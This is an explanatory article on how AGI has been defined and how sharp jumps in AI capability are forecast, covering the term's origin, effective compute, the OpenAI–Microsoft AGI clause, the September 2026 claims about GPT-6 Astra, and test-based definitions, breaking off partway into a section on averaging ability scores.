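# Definitions of AGI and How Sharp Jumps in AI Capability Are Forecast

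## Where the term AGI comes from and what counts as a jump

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks. The term distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition, yet companies write AGI into their missions and contracts, and forecasters publish dates for its arrival. Many people also expect AI capability to rise very sharply at some point, either on the way to AGI or soon after it. That expectation is separate from the definition, although people often discuss the two together.

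### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" comes from arms control. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular manufacturing. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each upset the military balance between states, and used the term for the kind of AI that could do this. It meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples were running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

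Almost nobody adopted the phrase. It came into circulation separately about five years later, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects and had no good title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title was "Real AI", which seemed likely to annoy other researchers by implying that their AI wasn't real. "Strong AI" was another option, but the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

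A research field then formed around the term. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel described a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a conference series that began in Memphis in 2008. The workshop revealed that many researchers had been working on general AI quietly for fear of harming their reputations. The stigma remained in 2010, when DeepMind, the London laboratory where Legg has since worked, started with the aim of building general AI. Its chief executive, Hassabis (2023), recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that many people then thought the idea "farfetched science fiction". In 2018, OpenAI published a charter that made safe and beneficial AGI the company's mission and defined AGI by performance at "economically valuable work". *Our principles*, a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), keeps that mission.

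The meaning of AGI changed over time. Gubrud's version required a system that industry and armies could use. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) summarises the version that Legg and Goertzel spread as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. That version did not mention usefulness or physical work, or specify which tasks and which people it meant.

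AGI is hard to define partly because "intelligence" is. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered more than seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They thought many of these made the same point in different words, and condensed the common features into their own definition, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This reasonably treats intelligence as a matter of degree, but it does not set the cut-off that AGI needs. Somebody still has to decide how much ability, over how wide a range, is enough. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that this is why more evidence about AI systems does not end the dispute. Rival definitions measure different things, so the same system can pass under one and fail under another.

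### How developers train and test a language model

Most current debate about AGI concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages.

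Pre-training is the stage that uses the most data. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, which predicts each next fragment from the text before it. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. After weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help with prediction. Post-training then turns the network into something people can use. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a reward or a penalty, and has its weights adjusted to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code runs.

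Reinforcement learning with automatic checks is also the main method for training reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified it line by line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues before choosing the coffee bean. The extra steps require more computing power every time someone uses the model.

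AI researchers use "compute" to mean both computing chips and the number of calculations they perform. For years, developers improved models mostly by using more compute in pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute used when the model is run. A forecaster who tracks only the size of pre-training runs will therefore miss part of what drives progress.

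Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred science questions marked right or wrong. Benchmarks make trends visible, but they can hide a jump or falsely suggest one. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models already score above 90% on one widely used set of undergraduate-level examinations, which leaves almost no room for a large improvement to show. A score can also rise because the test questions were in the training data, even if the model has improved little on other tasks.

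### Effective compute

Raw compute doesn't fully measure what goes into a model, because algorithms improve too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats this algorithmic progress in two seemingly equivalent ways, as the same capability from less training compute or as more capability from the same compute. Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one measure, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the older methods.

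*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the exact form. Suppose training with an old algorithm and compute *C* reaches some level of performance. If a new algorithm reaches the same level with only *C*/*f*, then *f* is the gain from the new algorithm, and each unit of compute now does the work of *f* old units:

effective compute = *f* × physical compute

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through a case in which algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. A training run that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would need a little over 1,000 two years later. If a developer also quadrupled its physical compute in a year, its effective compute would rise twelvefold, since the two factors multiply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from pre-training is actually growing more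 than tenfold a year.

These figures are less certain than they look. The threefold rate rests on an estimate that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval from less than twofold to more than sixfold. The gain *f* can also depend on the size of the training run, so a multiplier measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

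### Three kinds of jump

People use "jump" for at least three different patterns. The scores below illustrate them on an invented capability index with no upper limit. In every row, the index rises by 10 points a year until Year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Level jump | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
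| Faster trend | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Threshold crossing: score | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Threshold crossing: share of reports drafted by AI | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 60% | 70% | 75% |

A level jump is a one-off gain far above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. For example, a score that has been rising 10 points a year reaches 70 in Year 4 instead of the predicted 50, then goes back to rising 10 points a year. It stays 20 points above the earlier trend, which equals two years of ordinary progress.

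With a faster trend, the rate of progress rises and stays higher. The score in Year 4 is only 60, but the index now gains 20 points a year, so its lead over the old trend widens from 10 points in Year 4 to 40 by Year 7. The two patterns can occur together if a sudden gain starts a period of faster progress.

A single surprising result is not enough to tell which of them is under way. Suppose a forecaster in Year 4 of the level-jump row has just seen a 30-point gain. If the forecaster takes 30 points as the new yearly pace, they will predict 160 for Year 7, but the true figure will be 100. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the first year of a faster trend as a lucky release and predict 90 for Year 7 when the index will reach 120. Telling the cases apart takes several more results, which arrive after most decisions about the surprise have been made.

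Whether growth looks like a jump also depends on the scale. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the latest year adds far more than all earlier years combined, but the growth rate is constant and the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Anyone claiming that progress has sped up therefore needs to specify the quantity and the scale, or the claim may describe only ordinary exponential growth.

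In a threshold crossing, AI's practical effect changes sharply while the score rises at its usual rate. Suppose an office can use AI to draft reports, but its staff must check each draft. While the index is below about 55, checking and fixing a draft takes longer than writing the report by hand, so the office hardly uses the system. In Year 5 the index passes 55 and the drafts start to save time. Within a year, most reports start as AI drafts. The index rises by 10 points that year, as it does every year.

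### AGI without a jump, and a jump without AGI

Suppose everyone agrees to call a system AGI once it scores 75 on this index. Under steady progress, AI passes that mark between Year 6 and Year 7 with an ordinary 10-point gain. The crossing counts as a jump only if the consequences also change sharply at that point, which the definition doesn't guarantee. If employers hand a little more work to AI each year, at the same pace before and after it reaches 75, then AGI has arrived without a jump.

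A jump can also happen without reaching AGI. In the level-jump row, the system gains three years' worth of progress during Year 4 but scores only 70, still below the AGI threshold. The office in the last row undergoes its upheaval at a score of 60. AlphaGo, which DeepMind unveiled in 2015, is a real example. It was the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go, an achievement Google DeepMind describes as "considered a decade ahead of its time". That is a company's account of its own work, and it compares AlphaGo with what people expected, which is weaker evidence than a measured trend. Even if the description is right, AlphaGo could only play Go, so it was far from AGI by any definition that requires breadth.

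A jump can still change when AGI arrives. With either the level jump or the faster trend, the index passes 75 by Year 5, two years earlier than with steady progress. But forecasting AGI is different from forecasting a jump, and evidence for one forecast may have little bearing on the other.

Some writers expect the consequences of AI to change sharply when it reaches AGI. Morris and colleagues define a level called "Competent AGI", at which a system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and suggest that reaching it may set off rapid social change. This is a conjecture about how society would respond, since a system just above the median is barely more capable than one just below it. Gubrud doubted that there would be a clear moment when AI equalled humans, and expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".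 Today's systems, which do very well on some hard tasks and fail some easy ones, fit that expectation fairly well. A contract can also create a sharp change. If two companies agree that certain rights end when AGI arrives, those rights end on that day however smoothly the technology has advanced, so a great deal depends on whose definition the contract uses.

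## How AI companies define AGI and who decides that it has arrived

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended when OpenAI reached AGI. Both companies therefore needed to know what would count as AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter already defined the term, but too loosely to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

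### The OpenAI Charter definition

In OpenAI's Charter, the term AGI covers "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, checked the text against an archived copy and found that it hasn't changed since at least March 2019. One clear advantage of the definition is that it concerns work, which people can observe and price, and not whether a machine understands anything or is conscious. But anyone using it as a test would first have to decide more precisely what almost every word means.

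The Charter doesn't specify how much supervision a system can need and still count as "highly autonomous." A system that works for a week from a one-line instruction is more autonomous than one that needs approval at every step. Requiring no supervision at all would be stricter than the standard for most employees, whose managers review their work.

The plural "systems" is ambiguous too. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and within days it presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noted that the proposed proof still faced independent scrutiny and that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model had produced it, while Astra formalised and checked it. A sound proof would be evidence that OpenAI has AGI if the definition covers everything a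 company has built, but it would not be evidence that Astra is AGI if a single system has to do all the work.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed, cost or reliability, and these can conflict. An AI bookkeeper might work a hundred times faster than a person and make fewer small mistakes, but once a year record a large payment that never happened, an error no human bookkeeper would make. Whether it outperforms the human depends on how much that error costs. The Charter also doesn't specify which humans it means. An average bookkeeper is easier to outperform than an excellent one, and a bookkeeper who uses the latest AI tools is harder to outperform than either. If the standard is people with AI tools, it rises with every new model, because those people can use the new model too.

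"Most" presumably means more than half, but the Charter doesn't specify whether that means half of tasks, wages or working hours. Suppose computer-based tasks make up 60% of the distinct tasks that employers pay people to do, 55% of total wages and 40% of working hours. A system that outperforms people at all of these tasks but no others would meet the definition if measured by tasks or wages, but not by hours. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a literal reading might require robots that can clean hotel rooms and repair roofs.

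The phrase "economically valuable" is the most problematic part of the definition because what people will pay for changes. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Johnson also argued that the definition ranks productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. For example, it counts a nanny's childcare as economically valuable work but excludes the same care from a parent.

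AI itself also changes prices. If AI takes over translation and the price of a translated page falls by 99%, translation will shrink to a tiny share of the economy's value unless demand grows about a hundredfold. The work that people still do better will make up a larger share. AI systems could keep improving for years and still outperform people at less than half of "economically valuable work", because each task they master becomes cheap.

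OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson objects that nobody has specified which humans, at which tasks, under what conditions or with what tools.

### OpenAI's levels and other companies' definitions

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes the levels, based on a Bloomberg report. Level 1 is conversational chatbots. Level 2 systems, called "Reasoners", solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Level 3 systems are agents, which take actions. Level 4 systems help with invention, and Level 5 systems can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI's executives placed the company at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

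The scale doesn't mention AGI. Goldman asked whether it would arrive at Level 4, Level 5 or some later level that OpenAI hadn't announced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed content to leave this open. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people, and that he hoped the levels would replace the yes-or-no question with something more specific, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

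The levels describe kinds of activity but don't set a standard for how well a system must do them, so a system that books the wrong flight half the time still counts as an agent. By September 2026, Astra could operate ordinary software by itself and had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. These abilities fit the descriptions of Levels 3 and 4, but they don't establish what share of paid work Astra could do better than people, which is the Charter's criterion.

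Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly avoids the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the term was imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction, and used "powerful AI" instead. By this Amodei meant a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, using a computer as a remote employee would. It would have no body, though it could direct robots and laboratory equipment, and its owner could run millions of copies at once.

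Google DeepMind uses the scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, which runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". In public statements, the company usually describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. In its 2025 paper on AGI safety, it set a much higher standard and planned for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

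| Definition | Compared with | Range of work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded |
| OpenAI's Level 5 | A whole organisation | Everything that organisation does | Not specified |
| Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields, including long tasks done alone | Only by directing equipment through a computer |
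| Google DeepMind's safety paper | The top 1% of skilled adults | A wide range of mental tasks | Excluded |

These definitions can't be ranked on a single scale from easy to hard. A system could meet Amodei's description and fail the Charter's, because brilliance at biology and programming doesn't enable it to do physical work such as roofing. A cheap, tireless system of middling ability might meet the Charter's definition but not Amodei's, if "outperform" includes cost. Two companies may therefore give different dates for AGI even if they expect the same progress.

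### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power but didn't want to become a product company. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the rules that Goldman quotes from OpenAI's description of its structure, the board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Microsoft would then have kept the older models but lost the most valuable one, on the decision of a board it didn't control. The board had little to guide that decision except the Charter.

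In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more concrete test, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Willison repeats this from TechCrunch's summary of The Information's article, so the account is third-hand. The companies had not disclosed the agreement.

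If the report is accurate, the contract and the Charter used the term AGI for two different things. A company could earn $100 billion from an advertising system that can do nothing else. It could also build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and earn very little, because competitors have built similar systems and prices have collapsed. Since the test concerned the *ability* to generate profits, someone would have had to forecast the profits before OpenAI earned them. The test still made sense for Microsoft, because it protected Microsoft's return and kept OpenAI from ending the arrangement early by announcing an impressive model.

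OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Much less now depended on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, as TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* explained. AGI would still have made Microsoft's rights nonexclusive and allowed OpenAI to offer its programming interface, which other firms use to build on its models, outside Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

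The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had not published the panel's criteria or its members' names, and had given it no clear definition of AGI to apply. TechRadar was therefore too generous in taking the panel as a sign that AGI had become a formal technical milestone. An outside panel is a check on a company that wants to declare it has reached AGI, but the value of this panel's verdict would have depended on the standard the companies gave it.

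On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The statement didn't include the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the reported $100 billion test still applied or had been replaced in October.

Two months later, on 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to terms that depend on fixed dates and a payment cap rather than on the arrival of AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology site The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer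 applied.

### What each side stood to gain

Under the original terms, declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI's best technology from Microsoft's licence. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, since Microsoft would have lost the technology it had invested in. TechRadar describes Microsoft as uncomfortable that OpenAI could make the declaration almost arbitrarily. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed AGI milestones that companies award themselves as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may well have been right, but Microsoft also had the most to lose if OpenAI claimed such a milestone.

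The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI, but the company also had reasons to hold back. It had gone to Microsoft for capital, and a contested declaration would have meant a fight with a partner it needed. It also had to consider the public. Goldman suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might prefer its levels to the word AGI because the word frightened people, and because being "on the verge of Level 2" made the company look neither behind nor alarmingly far ahead.

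OpenAI had meanwhile stopped describing AGI as a single moment. In a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, it described the first AGI as one step in a series of increasingly useful systems. That October, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a different target, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define it when the time came instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder saw a contradiction between this approach and the new Microsoft contract, which still depended on a single declaration of AGI, and the contradiction lasted until April 2026.

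Once the clause was gone, calling a model AGI no longer changed what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other, but the label could still attract customers, investors and staff. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one. This slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI had delayed Astra for extra safety testing, and a formal claim to have built AGI would have led people to ask whether the company was ready for it. But Microsoft no longer had its old legal reason to object, and within five months OpenAI's president was using the word in front of reporters.

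### The claims of September 2026

Altman was the first to comment, and he was sceptical. He discussed Astra and reaching AGI in a podcast interview, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, released on 1 September, two days before the launch. Information Age quotes him as calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". 凤凰网's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, gives a fuller version, in which Altman calls AGI, at best, a very poorly defined term and adds that he was going to call it just an irrelevant marketing term. The harsher phrase was therefore something of an aside, which is not clear from Information Age's combined quotation.

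Altman had been saying similar things for some time, calling AGI "a very sloppy term" in the January 2025 interview and "not a super-useful term" that summer, as Fortune (2025) reported in an article on the industry's retreat from the word. Later he told the Big Technology Podcast that "we never defined that", a remark Windows Central quoted. This claim is odd because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI, unless he meant a definition precise enough to apply. He still made predictions, and in July 2026 he described AGI as very close and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model as near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

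Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, was much more willing to use the term when he briefed reporters on Astra on 3 September, and he ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

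When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman didn't say yes. He replied that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That was an unusual description, since less than a year earlier a panel of experts was supposed to verify AGI. OpenAI's official account didn't use the term. Its launch posts listed test results, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

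Some coverage failed to separate Brockman's opinion from OpenAI's position. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company itself said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and placed the Charter's definition beside the claim as though OpenAI had applied it. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is more accurate, since Brockman did tell reporters "I do think we're there", though he was speaking for himself. 凤凰网 places that quote in the press call. The AGI Society attributes it to a different interview, but the transcript of that interview doesn't contain it.

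Brockman explained what he meant most fully in the other interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". People had their own definitions, and the idea was "almost this blurry thing". The closest he came to a criterion was a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, whatever the technical method. He then said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

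That last statement is a forecast about opinion. It could come true because Astra is extraordinarily capable or because most people have a low threshold for AGI, and Brockman didn't say where the threshold lies. The Next Web reported that he had used the Charter's definition, which it gave as systems "generally smarter than humans". Those words come from OpenAI's other, looser definition, and Brockman didn't commit to either one in the interview or in his quoted remarks at the briefing.

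On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X, noted that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and wrote, without qualification, "AGI has arrived." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) printed the whole post, which contains no definition of AGI. Huang had deleted an earlier version that gave the number of chips as 300,000, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

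Huang had used at least two definitions before. Fox Business reports that he and Nvidia had defined AGI as a system that passes professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields with top-tier scores. In March 2026 he used a different measure when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. Fridman had asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Huang's evidence then was the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The March claim is also hard to reconcile with AGI arriving in September.

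Nvidia also had a larger financial interest in the claim than almost anyone. The Next Web reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and that Huang's post promised another 400,000 chips, which Nvidia had yet to book as sales. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". On the same day, Pachocki published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it does mean that the claim needed support beyond his own authority, and his post offered only the number of chips and a list of OpenAI's earlier successes.

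### What critics answered

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The AGI Society similarly criticised both men for not specifying a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and the two men's statements do not contain any of these.

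Other critics argued that Astra fell short of AGI, which is harder to establish without a definition. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if researchers couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such gaps only count against AGI if AGI requires matching *all* human mental abilities. The Charter's definition covers most paid work, so a system could meet it and still fail at some things a child can do. Johnson argued more carefully that nobody could judge Astra to be AGI, because no definition was stable enough.

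Researchers who helped establish the field of AGI also disagreed. Goertzel, who had popularised the term, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that he had used Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. Speed might satisfy the Charter's "outperform", but Goertzel clearly wants something more. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, argued that a truly intelligent system should learn better than people do from far less reading. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, took the opposite view and told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, which could already attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. That would date AGI's arrival several years earlier than Brockman and Huang did.

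Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepted that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, but it also faulted one of the critics, Marcus, for arguing from a different definition of AGI than the one he had helped to develop. He used a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester considered closer to superintelligence. The objection is partly fair, because a critic who changes the test after a strong result is doing the same thing as Huang, in the opposite direction.

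The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test produced one of Astra's best-publicised scores, called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Walsh thought there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general. The foundation's test, for example, measures only how efficiently a system adapts to unfamiliar problems.

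## Definitions that score an AI system on tests of general ability

Brockman and Huang spoke of AGI's arrival without naming a test that Astra had passed. Researchers have proposed several tests. Most compare a system with people on a range of mental tasks, while a few measure how well it handles tasks that are new to it.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so it should not require consciousness or human-like thinking. It should cover both the range of tasks and how well the system does them. It should leave out physical tasks but include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system should be able to qualify through tests alone, without being deployed, because laws or public opinion can keep a capable system out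 of use. The tests should use tasks that resemble things people value in real life, even if these are harder to score. The definition should also describe stages on the way to AGI, not just the endpoint.

The resulting grid has six levels of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
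| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | Online crowd of human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
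| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be ASI) |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. A system that translates as well as the median translator is therefore only Competent, even though it translates better than almost everyone alive. A general system must perform at a given level on most tasks to be rated at that level. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated it Emerging overall.

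The grid shows clearly where people disagree about AGI. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that leading language models such as GPT-4 were already AGI, a view that fits the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's Charter with Virtuoso, three levels higher, and most other definitions with Competent.

The grid doesn't determine whether a particular system qualifies, because it comes without a benchmark. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include, whether any are compulsory and how many a system must pass. They expect the pass mark to be very high, though probably not 100%. A system that beats the median skilled adult at 85 out of 100 tasks is Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80% but not if it is 90%. If learning new skills is compulsory and is among the 15 tasks the system fails, it isn't Competent AGI at either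 pass mark.

They suggest showing that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Testers would keep adding new tasks until the remaining failures were too rare or specialised to matter in practice. This is sensible, but it can't give a date for AGI until somebody chooses a fixed set of tasks and a pass mark.

### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It sets the categories of ability to test and the marks for each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people did well. The theory divides general intelligence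 into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and divides those into narrower ones, such as finding the rule behind a pattern.

Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describing the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
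| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
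| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition specifies kinds of task but no fixed set of questions, so a developer can't raise the score just by training on known answers. Anyone can test a system and mark it by hand, but two honest markers may reach different totals.

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it loses anything a user teaches it unless software supplies the information again. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". One example is pasting an entire project into the text that the model reads before each answer, which they argue is expensive, overloads the model's attention and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

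### Why the average matters

The total is an arithmetic mean, which allows a strength to make up for a weakness. Consider a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth:

arithmetic mean = (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

geometric mean = (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. A system that scores 90% on all ten abilities would get 90% under either the geometric or the arithmetic mean. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits it. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

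Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the penalty for weaknesses into a single number. The method uses a family of averages. For ability scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

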